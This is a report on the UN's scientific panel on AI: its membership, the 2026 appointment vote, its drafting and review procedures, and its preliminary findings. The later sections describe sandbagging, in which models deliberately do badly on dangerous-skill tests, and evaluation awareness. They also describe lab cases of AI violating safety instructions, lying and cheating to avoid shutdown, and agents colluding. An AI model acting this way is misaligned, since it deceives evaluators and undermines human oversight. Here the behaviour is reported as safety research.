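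The founding resolution has no rule for people with two nationalities, and the UN lists only one country for each member. The resolution also has no rule for people with several affiliations, such as Yoshua Bengio, who has posts at the Université de Montréal and the non-profit LawZero and founded the research institute Mila. Because the limit applies to "selected candidates", a third member could apparently take a job at Princeton after being selected and stay on the Panel.

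The Panel's geography changes considerably when members are counted by where they are based instead of by nationality. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, found that the United States rises from two members to nine and the United Kingdom from one to four, while Africa falls from eight to three. The table extends this comparison to the UN's five regional groups, which governments use to share out seats in UN bodies. Its last column sorts Kherroubi Garcia's country totals into those groups, with the posts on the UN's page as a guide to the countries the article doesn't name.

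| UN regional group | Member states | Panel members by nationality | Panel members by place of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 25 |

The "others" in the Western group include Australia, Canada, Israel, Türkiye and the United States. The group has 15% of the UN's member states, 38% of the Panel by nationality and 63% by place of work. A few placements are debatable. For instance, Kherroubi Garcia's total for the United States seems to include Maria Ressa, who teaches at Columbia University but co-founded Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines. Moving her to Asia-Pacific would not change the overall pattern.

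African members who work outside Africa account for half of the Western group's gain of ten. Besides Dieng and El-Assady, they include Rita Orji, a Nigerian at Dalhousie University in Canada, and Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor at the University of Luxembourg who is from Burkina Faso. The three African members who work in Africa are Vukosi Marivate at the University of Pretoria, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende at Makerere University in Uganda, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

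Kherroubi Garcia thinks the pattern reflects Africa's "brain drain" and rich countries' power over technology, but also argues that emigrants keep their original perspective and gain another. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, by a writer who has worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency, is much more critical. It argues that the Panel includes mobile individuals from poor countries but not those countries' institutions, so a seat for a Senegalese professor at Princeton does little for universities in Dakar.

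Both are partly right, because representation on the Panel has more than one purpose. An emigrant may know well how AI systems handle the languages of her home country, and may keep strong ties there. Bissyandé, for example, co-founded an AI centre at Université Joseph Ki-Zerbo in Burkina Faso. But someone who works at an African university probably knows better what computing power researchers there can afford or what the country's health ministry is buying this year. Nationality is a poor measure of success if governments wanted the Panel to strengthen research institutions in developing countries as well as hear from their citizens.

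The *Envoy* article also claims that more than two thirds of the members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there. On the UN's list, only about half of the members have a nationality from a rich or industrialised country, so the claim depends on second nationalities that the UN doesn't list. The related claim that most members work for Northern institutions or multinational companies is consistent with the count by place of work.

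### Disciplines and employers

Guterres's list had 19 women and 21 men, but it was less balanced by discipline. Kherroubi Garcia counted two physicists and one member each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine. The other 32 or so were in computer science, engineering and nearby fields. The count seems to go by what members studied, since it has an entry for English but none for journalism, Ressa's profession. It also has no entry for economics, although Leslie Teo, who leads work on a large language model for Southeast Asia, was once chief economist at the Singaporean investment fund GIC.

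The members counted as computer scientists work on different subjects. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil works on neural networks, Juho Kim of South Korea studies how people interact with AI, and Korolova studies AI's effects on society. Among the other members, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics is an expert on children's rights online, Mark Coeckelbergh of Belgium is a philosopher of technology, and Bilal Mateen of Pakistan trained as a physician and is chief AI officer at PATH, a global health organisation. Melahat Bilge Demirköz, a Turkish physicist, uses AI models to analyse radiation in space.

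The Panel has few specialists in some of the subjects governments asked it to cover. It must assess AI's effects on jobs, where a labour economist would be useful, and compare findings on regulation, where it has one lawyer by Kherroubi Garcia's count. Members can read research outside their fields and consult outside experts, but a panel with 32 computer scientists and engineers will find it easier to judge claims about a model's capabilities than about its effect on wages.

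Judging by the main post in each member's UN biography, 28 of the 40 are academics, seven work for companies, three for public research organisations, and two in journalism or the non-profit sector. The academics include Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico, although his biography mentions no employer. Some members hold more than one post. Silvio Savarese, for example, is counted under companies as chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, but he is also a professor at Stanford.

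Four of the seven company employees work for large American technology firms: Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Tadesse at Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel at Meta, and Savarese. Andrei Neznamov of Russia is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank that also develops AI. The other two work for smaller companies. Román Orús of Spain co-founded Multiverse Computing, and Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde heads CoastGIS.

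Some of the academics also have commercial ties. Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, Piotr Sankowski of Poland co-founded MIM Solutions, and Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates is a founding partner at Ghamut. Wang Jian founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business and now directs a Chinese public laboratory. None of the members has a listed post at OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the companies with the most capable models.

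Governments could have excluded company employees altogether. The European Commission required the 60 experts it recruited for its own scientific panel on AI to be independent of any AI provider. That rule would almost certainly have excluded Barral and Nickel, and probably Tadesse and Savarese too. The UN chose disclosure instead, with the limit of two people per company. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) reported Guterres's assurance that members would serve independently of "any government, company, or institution". Whether that is realistic for people who draw a company salary concerns the Panel's independence more than how the UN selected them.

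### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by a recorded vote, which the United States had requested. According to the United Nations, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Assembly often makes appointments without a vote, as it had earlier in the same meeting when it appointed two people, one of them American, to the Joint Inspection Unit, a UN oversight body.

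The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, told the General Assembly that the Panel and the Global Dialogue exceeded the UN's mandate, and that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle new technologies. She warned that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies with authority over AI. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that she also objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The United States preferred to work on AI with "like-minded nations".

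The argument about the mandate is a weak objection to the Panel itself. The Panel cannot regulate anything or tell governments what to do, and the General Assembly has had a scientific committee on atomic radiation since 1955. The objection applies better to the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss AI policy, although they cannot use it to impose rules on one another either. A government that wants the UN to stay out of AI policy could reasonably worry that the Panel's findings will create demand for international rules, but that concern is about the Panel's political effects rather than its legal powers.

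The nationality limit reduces the risk of authoritarian influence by allowing each country at most two of the 40 seats. China has two members and Russia has one. A government can still put pressure on its own nationals, and members from different countries could act together, but a small group could not easily control a report by 40 people.

The complaint about transparency was the strongest of the three. The UN had published its criteria and the number of applicants, but not how it narrowed 2,600 names to 40. Even the Group of 77 and China, who supported the list, did not say that the selection had been transparent. They recalled that they had always wanted a transparent, inclusive and merit-based selection, and praised Guterres for the geographical spread of his candidates.

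Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about one member, Neznamov. He accused Neznamov of close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank, and saw a potential conflict of interest. Neznamov's UN biography confirms the post, at Sberbank, and adds that he chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Other members also have roles close to their governments. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Ukraine has obvious reasons to see the Russian case differently, since Russia invaded it in 2022.

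Delegations voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not approve 39 candidates and reject one. Its abstention was compatible with support for the Panel. Ukraine had joined a statement welcoming the Panel, which Cyprus delivered for the European Union and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. The statement called on members to uphold the Panel's scientific excellence and independence, which these countries considered essential to its legitimacy.

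Supporters wanted different things from the Panel. China called helping countries build their capacity to use AI the "core issue", and it wanted the Panel's methods and reports to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Iran insisted that developing countries' voices "must be heard" and that these countries should benefit from impartial scientific guidance. The Group of 77 and China linked that guidance to technological autonomy and to access to AI on fair terms. Mexico's delegate praised the selection itself, both for the diligence behind it and for its "solid balance" of technical, disciplinary and geographic perspectives. Like the Group of 77 and China, he regretted that there had been a vote.

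Neither the UN's summary of the meeting nor the Associated Press gives a reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention. Both countries departed from the position of their own bloc, the Group of 77, which endorsed the list in a joint statement. Paraguay's government is close to the Trump administration and may have wanted to support it, but Tunisia's abstention is harder to explain.

### How much support did the vote show?

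Of the 121 states recorded in the result, 117 voted in favour. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not take part, so the votes in favour came from about 61% of the membership. The *Envoy* article reports that small island states and smaller African countries were absent especially often, and interprets absence as a quiet way to express dissatisfaction.

That interpretation of their absence is possible but rather speculative. Small countries have small missions in New York, which cannot send someone to every meeting, and the UN recording of this one lasts only 41 minutes. Some countries may also have been unable to vote, because a state that owes the UN two years of contributions can lose that right. African and island states also had less reason than most to protest, since they belong to the groups that pressed hardest for a UN role in AI.

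The vote is better evidence of American isolation. The Associated Press noted that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, alongside Russia and China. They accepted the list despite the American complaint about transparency. The UN's summary includes no similar complaint from any of them, although the UK asked the new members to publish their procedures. But voting in favour did not commit any government to fund the Panel, share data with it or act on its reports.

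The United States changed its tactics between August 2025 and the vote on the appointment. In August, it let the Panel's founding resolution pass without a vote. At the same meeting, it cast the only vote against another text, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It was evidently willing to stand alone that day but did not think the Panel worth a vote, as it did six months later. Opening a discussion with the Co-Chairs in June 2026, the President of the General Assembly said that the appointment had reflected "growing recognition among member states" of the need for such work, according to a United Nations transcript. The two meetings don't show growth, since there was no count on the founding resolution and the only major country whose position visibly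 changed became more hostile.

Kumar and Palmer applied as individuals and serve in a personal capacity, so their seats do not mean that the American government accepts the Panel. Their government voted against the list that contained their names, but they were still appointed. The Panel has a good deal of American expertise without American political support. By Kherroubi Garcia's count, nine of its members work in the United States, and four members work for American technology companies. The American government's opposition could still matter if it discourages officials from cooperating with the Panel or companies from giving it information.

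## How does the Panel write and agree a report?

When the 40 members first met on 3 March 2026, they had less than four months to produce a report and no rules for doing so. Oweke points out in the Council on Foreign Relations article that they had to write the rules while drafting the report. Most of what is publicly known about those rules comes from the closing pages of the preliminary report and the Co-Chairs' briefing to the General Assembly on 19 June. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) reproduces the briefing from an automatic recording.

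### Co-Chairs and working groups

The preliminary report's list of members gives a title only to Bengio and Ressa, so the Panel had probably not elected any Vice-Chairs by July. By Bengio's account, the members made the main procedural decisions together. They divided themselves into seven working groups, whose themes they chose as a full Panel:

- advances in AI science
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
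- the economy, including jobs and development
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Members ranked the groups by where they thought their expertise would be most useful. In each group, a volunteer facilitator kept the work on schedule, circulated drafts and raised problems at a weekly meeting of the whole Panel. Bengio said that facilitators had no extra say over the content. Members agreed unanimously that anyone could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings.

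The third chapter of the preliminary report has seven parts, which match the seven groups, so each group probably drafted the part on its own theme. The report credits the whole Panel, and outsiders cannot readily tell who wrote what. Who wrote each part matters because most members are computer scientists or engineers, so the group on the economy must have relied more on people working outside their field.

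In April the members added a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text and make sure no task was forgotten. It met weekly, and any member could attend. Most members therefore had two or three Panel meetings a week on top of their ordinary jobs.

The editorial group may have had considerable influence, since urgent decisions just before a deadline are often about what to cut. Opening its meetings to everyone was a sensible safeguard, but it only helped members who had time to attend.

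### The secretariat and the drafting staff

The preliminary report, published by the United Nations, names 21 people in the secretariat. None of them is a member of the Panel.

| Role | People | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies |
| Coordination and support | 3 | Digital Office |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | Digital Office |
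| Communications | 3 | Digital Office |
| Editing and drafting support | 3 | United Nations University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), the UN human rights office (2), the UN Industrial Development Organization (1), the UN peace operations department (1) |

The three drafting staff come from the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research and teaching institution. They answer to the Panel on the content and language of their text, and to UNU on administrative matters such as their employment. They must also share the text with the secretariat and keep to its timetable. The preliminary report says this arrangement is meant to protect the Panel's scientific independence.

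The split protects the drafting staff from instructions better than from informal pressure. If the members wanted to say that a UN agency's AI training programme had achieved little, a UN official could not order the drafter to soften the sentence. But officials could see it before publication, and the drafter would still depend on a UN institution for a job. Partly for this reason, some critics want a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat.

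The preliminary report describes no such arrangement for the nine rapporteurs and doesn't explain what they did. In UN meetings, a rapporteur usually records the discussion and summarises it afterwards, so these nine may have taken notes for the working groups. Their summaries could have affected the text if members drafted from them. Ressa told the General Assembly that the Panel's support staff had "clear and limited roles" but did not specify them. When the UK asked at the same meeting how panelists and non-panelists had shared the drafting, neither Co-Chair answered.

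### From the first meeting to publication

The Panel originally expected to publish a full annual report in July 2026. In June, the FAQ on its website still described the July publication as the "inaugural annual report". Bengio told the General Assembly that it had been clear from the beginning that the first report could not be comprehensive, because the members had so little time. They decided to deliver a preliminary assessment and publish the first annual report in 2027.

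The Panel's members met in person once, for three days in Madrid in April, after Spain offered to host them. They discussed the report's structure and scope and worked out what to do if a member disagreed with it. The editorial group also came out of this meeting. Bengio said the meeting set the tone for the drafting, called further retreats vital and asked governments to keep funding them.

The members did everything else online, in more than 60 meetings over about three months. If the seven working groups and the full Panel had each met weekly for three months, they would have held about 100 meetings, so either the groups started late or the count omits some sessions. Ressa said the members had "roughly a month to argue this all out", which suggests the main debate took place after Madrid.

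The Panel added new evidence to the report until late in the process. The reference list includes data on AI companies that the research group Epoch AI published on 28 May and an Associated Press article of 1 June about a lawsuit linking a chatbot to a teenager's suicide. By 19 June Bengio had reported that the members had signed off, so they probably had less than three weeks to read the complete text, with its latest sources, a final time. The Panel published the report on 1 July.

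### Agreeing on the text

The members looked for consensus first. Ressa said any member could challenge the wording, add evidence or record that they could not support a sentence. She found agreement across national lines "remarkably easy" on the great majority of issues, but also described moments of "hair-tearing frustration".

In Madrid, the members considered what to do if one of them objected to a conclusion strongly enough to put the whole report at risk. They decided that each member would read the finished text and either sign off on it or decline. The report would record any refusal at the end but would still be published. According to Bengio, nobody refused. The published report describes the text as a "broad consensus", and members are not all expected to endorse every point.

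This is a good rule for preventing a veto. Without it, a member under pressure from a government or an employer could threaten to block the report unless the others removed a passage. It is less useful for showing readers where scientists disagree, because a member would have to reject the whole report to dissent publicly. Someone who accepted 95% of the text but thought one finding was badly wrong would almost certainly sign.

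Ressa said that dissent over individual sentences "stays visible". She may have meant visible to other members in the drafts, since the co-chairs described no published record of such objections. Bengio added that members sometimes confined themselves to points on which a "sufficient majority" agreed. He did not define the term, so outsiders cannot tell from his account whether a finding that 25 of the 40 members accepted and 15 rejected would appear in the report.

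Ressa acknowledged that consensus has a drawback, because 40 people who must agree will "build toward the center". She told governments to read the report as the "floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That is right if the members mainly dropped claims that were more alarming than the ones they kept. But she also said that members from developing countries had pressed for attention to AI's opportunities, so the members could have dropped optimistic claims too. Without a record of what they left out, readers can't tell which kind they dropped more often.

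### Who checked the report before publication?

No outside review is publicly known, and the Panel has named no reviewers and published no comments or replies. The preliminary report mentions only the members' meetings when it describes how it was written. It calls the text a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which implies that this consultation had not yet happened. Bengio likewise told the General Assembly that the Panel might later set up a way to consult experts and others outside its membership. Members were free to consult outsiders informally, and some may well have done so.

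Governments apparently did not review the text before publication. Twelve days before it was published, South Korea's delegate said the Co-Chairs had shared only the "skeletons" of the report and asked to see the rest before the Global Dialogue. The Panel's findings do not need UN approval, although UN departments helped prepare the publication.

This makes one official description of the report misleading. Gill said in a United Nations press release that the realities the report describes were now "on the record, independently verified". Independent verification would usually mean that someone outside the Panel had checked whether its members described the studies they cite correctly and drew reasonable conclusions from them. The members did assess other people's research, and many of those studies had passed peer review at a journal.

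The members had open access to every draft and checked one another's work. A philosopher could question a computer scientist's claim about what AI agents understand, for example, and a physician could correct a passage on diagnosis. This review is weaker on subjects that only one or two members know, because the others have to trust them.

### How the IPCC does it

The IPCC's procedure includes outside expert review and government approval, neither of which the Panel's preliminary report went through. The table compares the two bodies' procedures step by step.

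| Step | IPCC | The Panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Making the rules | A plenary of member governments adopts them | The members made them during the work |
| Setting the outline | Governments help define the questions | The members chose the themes and structure |
| Drafting | Hundreds of authors, whom an elected Bureau picks from nominees | 40 members, with drafting support from UNU |
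| Reviewing | Outside experts comment on the first draft, then experts and governments on the second; authors must consider every comment | Members could read and challenge all drafts; no outside review is known |
| Approving | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters | Each member signs off or declines; nobody has a veto |
| Time | Six to seven years for an assessment cycle | Less than four months from first meeting to publication |

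The last row exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the IPCC produces several long reports in each cycle. Oweke puts the cycle of IPBES, the biodiversity body, at three years, which would still be too slow for a yearly report.

The Panel's report could use evidence from the month before publication. If the members had sent out two drafts for comment and then negotiated a summary with governments, they would have had to stop adding most new sources long before June. They also avoided a meeting where governments could have bargained over sentences about their own companies or their use of surveillance.

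They gave up a systematic way to find mistakes. Suppose a chapter's writers misread a study on wages and apply a result about software developers to all office workers. Under the IPCC's procedure, a labour economist can point this out before publication, and the writers have to respond. Under the Panel's procedure, the economist sees the chapter only when governments do.

However, the Panel could have saved time by dropping only line-by-line approval, which is slow, and keeping outside review. Outside experts can comment on a draft of about 50 pages within a few weeks because they don't have to agree on anything. With only three months available, the members may reasonably have decided that even this would take too long. That justification will be weaker for the 2027 annual report, which they have had much longer to prepare.

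Confidentiality is a further obstacle. Ressa listed strict limits on access to meetings and documents among the Panel's safeguards against interference. These limits make it harder for a company or government to lobby for changes to a draft, but they also keep out disinterested specialists who could improve it. To address this, the members could choose reviewers themselves, require them to disclose their interests and publish the reviewers' comments with the final report.

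### The unpublished rules

In February 2026 the UK's delegate asked the new members to agree on and publish their procedures, arguing that governments would widely use the reports only if they trusted the Panel's independence and scientific rigour, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. In June the UK asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology. The Co-Chairs answered other British questions, including one about the *International AI Safety Report*, but not this one. They may have replied later in writing, as the President of the General Assembly had invited them to.

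The Panel does not appear to have since published rules of procedure, a methods paper or a call for evidence. At the end of September 2026, its website menu listed its two publications, the members, a timeline, the FAQ and a page of resources, but none of these documents. The members clearly have some agreed procedures, since they used a sign-off process and Ressa mentioned confidentiality arrangements, but outsiders know about them only from short descriptions.

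In July, Tucker and colleagues complained that the preliminary report did not explain how members settle disagreements about content. They asked for a published method, including the threshold for consensus and the treatment of minority views, as well as meeting summaries and responses to expert feedback. The criticism was fair, although Bengio had described part of the answer to governments three weeks earlier. Publishing a method would be easy and would probably do no harm. Detailed records of deliberations are a harder case, because members might speak less freely about a government or company if they expected it to read their remarks.

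Bengio has worked under published rules as chair of the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out that project's principles and procedures in February 2024, almost a year before the first full edition. One principle was that the process should be "open and publicly known", subject to government confidentiality and security rules. The Panel's 40 members would have to agree on their own published rules, but they could use these as a precedent.

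The Panel also has not published a standard of review for its thematic briefs or annual reports, though Oweke says that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny. In June Ressa named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments among the possible subjects for briefs. The European Union suggested nine topics, including cybersecurity and jobs. The members instead devoted their first brief to the Hugging Face incident. They had written in their preliminary report that briefs would cover pressing issues "as they arise".

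Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the Panel chose this incident over all others and criticise the Panel's "structural opacity". The web page for the Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of a possible route to losing control of AI. That is a plausible reason to study it, but it doesn't show who proposed the subject, what alternatives the members considered or how they decided.

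The members released the brief on 21 September as an "advance unedited version", meaning that the UN's editors had not finished with it. This allowed them to publish while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. They promised to post updated versions on the same page and keep the earlier ones listed there. For the annual report, the Panel has promised "structured consultations" with scientists but has not announced how they will work. The next Global Dialogue is in May 2027, so outside experts would probably need a full draft by early spring for their comments to affect the text.

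## What did the first report find about AI's capabilities and dangers?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sums up its preliminary report in one warning: current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Its members arranged the evidence in two ways. The second chapter contains eight findings that cut across subjects, and the third covers seven domains, one for each working group. In short, the eight findings are:

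- AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them.
- Only a handful of actors have trained frontier models.
- The inputs and outcomes of AI are uneven across regions and languages.
- The AI divide is about influence over AI's development as well as access to it.
- AI needs a supportive environment to be useful.
- AI agents are a "step change" for governance.
- AI can erode the shared reality.
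- AI is transforming human rights, including children's rights.

The findings on concentration, regional and language gaps, the AI divide and usefulness mainly concern who controls AI and who gains from it. The other four findings contain most of the report's material on AI's capabilities and dangers, and the domain chapter adds detail.

### How fast are capabilities growing?

The Panel's evidence comes mostly from benchmarks, which are standardised tests for comparing models. The table lists its main figures, which date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. The best models have improved since.

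| Measure | What it tests | Earlier figure | Latest figure in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions meant to be hard for general-purpose models | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level scientific reasoning | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
| FrontierMath | Mathematical reasoning | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 |
| METR time horizon | Length of software tasks that agents can complete | Doubling every 6.6 months until October 2024 | Doubling every 4.6 months since |
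| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 40 benchmarks combined | 8.1 points a year until April 2024 | 15.3 points a year since |

Ressa highlighted Humanity's Last Exam at the launch, according to a United Nations transcript. Experts wrote its questions at the edge of human knowledge, so a jump in scores from 8% to 45% is impressive. But it only shows that models can answer many more hard questions with known answers. Research also involves choosing good questions and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong.

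The time horizon, a measure closer to practical work, is the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates it by measuring how long human experts need for a set of software tasks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses data in which the time horizon was about five minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is very uncertain, ranging from under two hours to more than 20. An agent that fails half the time is not ready to work alone, so the tasks one could safely delegate to it are probably much shorter.

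In its executive summary, the Panel says the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. That is growth of about 3.3 times a year at the slow end and eight times at the fast end. The slower figure is METR's older estimate. The estimated pace rose after METR added longer tasks to its test and removed flawed ones. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an article on the forum LessWrong, puts the new pace at about ten times a year, although its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. At any of these rates, agents would soon handle tasks that take programmers days or weeks, as the Panel suggests.

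The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests because models eventually score too close to the maximum on any single one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models score badly on it. A model gets a high score by doing well on difficult benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary. As Globaia notes, Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models are meaningful. Those two models came out about 14 months apart, and a rise of 15 points in a year is three quarters of the 20-point gap between them.

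Progress on the index has almost certainly been fast, but how much it has sped up is less certain. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of 17 record-setting models, using data through December 2025. Its 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the turning point could be anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. In a later update, Epoch AI put progress at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without this feature.

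The time horizon and the index both sped up in 2024, but they don't necessarily confirm each other. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a shared flaw in measurement could explain both accelerations. Benchmarks and models influence each other, so the tests are not independent measures. For example, if developers began training models much harder on programming and mathematics, scores in those subjects would accelerate even if models improved no faster at anything else. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which the Panel cites, compares four measures, but these include the same two and an index of mathematics tests.

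This is a good reason for caution about whether progress is accelerating, though not about whether it is continuing. The Panel is suitably careful in its domain chapter, where it writes that improvement "has not slowed down" and is "potentially accelerating". Ressa dropped the "potentially" at the launch and said the pace was accelerating.

### Why testing falls behind

None of these figures compares the growth of capabilities with the growth of people's ability to measure them. The Panel bases that comparison on a list of reasons why tests fail.

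Developers hold most of the evidence about their models' safety. They largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share, plus some disclosures required by law. Several companies restrict models that exceed a risk threshold, but they set the thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors examine.

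Test answers also leak into training data. A model that has memorised the solution to a published problem may fail a similar problem with different numbers, so its score exaggerates its ability. Evaluators increasingly keep their questions private to prevent this. Tests that become too easy understate ability instead, because two models can both score 99% even when one is far more capable than the other.

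Deception is harder to correct for. The Panel defines it as systematically misleading people or other AI agents about what a system knows, plans or can do, and reports that models may also recognise when someone is testing them, which researchers call "evaluation awareness". A model with both abilities could deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous skills, with or without being told to. The evidence is mostly experimental and includes Needham and colleagues (2025) on evaluation awareness and van der Weij and colleagues (2025) on deliberate underperformance. These experiments show that models can defeat a test this way, but not how many published safety results are wrong as a result.

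AI agents are difficult to test because they use tools and work for long periods without supervision. Two agents that behave well separately may come into conflict or collude when they interact. The Panel therefore wants evaluators to examine the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, not just the model.

Leaked test answers make a model look more capable than it is, while deliberate underperformance makes it look less dangerous. A government that receives a single score from a developer usually can't tell whether either error is present, or which is larger.

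### What could improve the tests?

The Panel describes three main responses. Evaluators can replace fixed questions with changing environments where a model has to carry out a task. These are harder to memorise and closer to real work, but they cost much more than fixed questions, and few organisations have paid for them.

Researchers can also look inside models. Some read the "chain of thought", the steps a model writes before it answers. This helps only if people can understand the steps and they reflect how the model reached its answer. Others train a second program to estimate from the model's internal activity whether it is being honest. Outside evaluators need much deeper access to commercial models for this than companies usually allow.

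The third response is to keep measuring AI systems after release, using anonymous usage data, user reports and records of incidents. The European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each maintain incident databases. This is probably the most practical option for most governments, because they can collect incident reports without access to a model's internals. But these reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and developers cannot see how people use open models on private computers.

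The World Council of Churches' *AI accountability before or after the fact* criticizes the Panel for calling for accountability without identifying mechanisms. This is somewhat harsh, since the Panel's members discuss human rights impact assessments and incident reporting, and counted more than 40 types of governance instrument. However, they also admit that there is little evidence on whether these instruments work, and they do not say which ones a government should adopt first.

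### The evidence dilemma

The Panel argues that governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but that the evidence may come too late for those decisions. It calls this the "evidence dilemma" and cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

In *AI explained*, an article for UN News, Dickinson gives a slightly different version of the dilemma, in which the technology may have moved on by the time enough data exist. At the launch, Bengio gave the example of studies of AI and jobs, which take one or two years while AI keeps improving. This delay is a separate problem, which governments can reduce by paying for faster studies and giving researchers access to company data. Faster studies help less if the harm is irreversible, because the first conclusive evidence may be the harm itself.

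The dilemma therefore applies much more to some dangers than to others. It applies best to a loss of control over powerful agents or a pandemic created with AI's help, where a single event could do permanent damage and there may be little data beforehand. It applies less to jobs, since governments could observe changes in employment and respond with benefits or retraining, even if late. It hardly applies to sexualised deepfakes of children, which already exist in large numbers and which call for effective enforcement more than further proof.

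If the Panel is right, a lack of conclusive evidence isn't enough reason for a government to do nothing, because waiting does harm if the danger is real. The government has good reason to hire people who can test models, to require incident reports, and to write rules that it must review every year or two. In the United Nations transcript, Bengio advises choosing policies that work in several possible futures. He said that some researchers think progress has reached a plateau while others expect the exponential trend to continue, and he called himself agnostic. Competent technical staff would be useful in either case. A ban on training larger models might prevent a disaster if progress continues, but it would serve little purpose if progress had already stopped.

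To decide whether to act, a government still has to estimate how likely and severe a harm is, and what prevention would cost. The argument applies equally to dangers that turn out to be imaginary, so governments can't use it to decide which warnings to believe. It also doesn't follow that they should adopt the strictest rule available, or that a danger is likely because nobody has disproved it. Early rules can be hard to reverse. For instance, an expensive licensing system might drive out small companies and leave a few large ones to lobby for keeping it.

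Ressa said that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it. António Guterres was less balanced, telling governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). That is sensible advice about building capacity, but the dilemma alone doesn't justify applying it to any particular regulation.

### Loss of control over AI agents

An agent can do harm more directly than a chatbot, because it may act before anyone has read its output. The Panel warns that as people give agents more freedom, the risk of losing control over them "grows significantly". Losing control here means people can no longer reliably direct or stop a system.

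The report's clearest evidence comes from laboratories, where AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members cite a 2024 survey of research by Park and colleagues as evidence that AI systems have also lied and cheated to avoid shutdown. They write that evidence of agents violating instructions is accumulating, and that there is no scientific guarantee against such violations.

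Experiments like these show what a model can do in a situation researchers have set up, but not how often an agent would resist a shutdown during ordinary work such as processing invoices. Good behaviour in a laboratory is not very reassuring either if models can recognise tests. Field evidence was scarce when the Panel wrote its report, which is one reason the Hugging Face incident, the subject of its September brief, was important.

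The Panel is also concerned that AI is speeding up its own development. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. The Panel considers these older results a lower bound because models have improved since. It also cites a Google blog post for the figure that AI generates 75% of developers' new code. Some forecasters expect a feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. Bengio told reporters that some in the industry think this could happen within 18 months to two years. He considered the scenario plausible but not certain.

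The usual safeguard is to have a person check an agent's work, but the Panel points out that adding a reviewer, even at every step, doesn't automatically improve the outcome. It thinks people should concentrate on tasks that involve great uncertainty, ethical judgment or results that software cannot yet verify. This seems right, since someone who must approve hundreds of routine actions a day will soon approve them without reading. However, governments have no agreed way to measure whether oversight works, and existing liability rules fit poorly when no identifiable person made the decision that caused the harm.

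### Cyberattacks and other misuse

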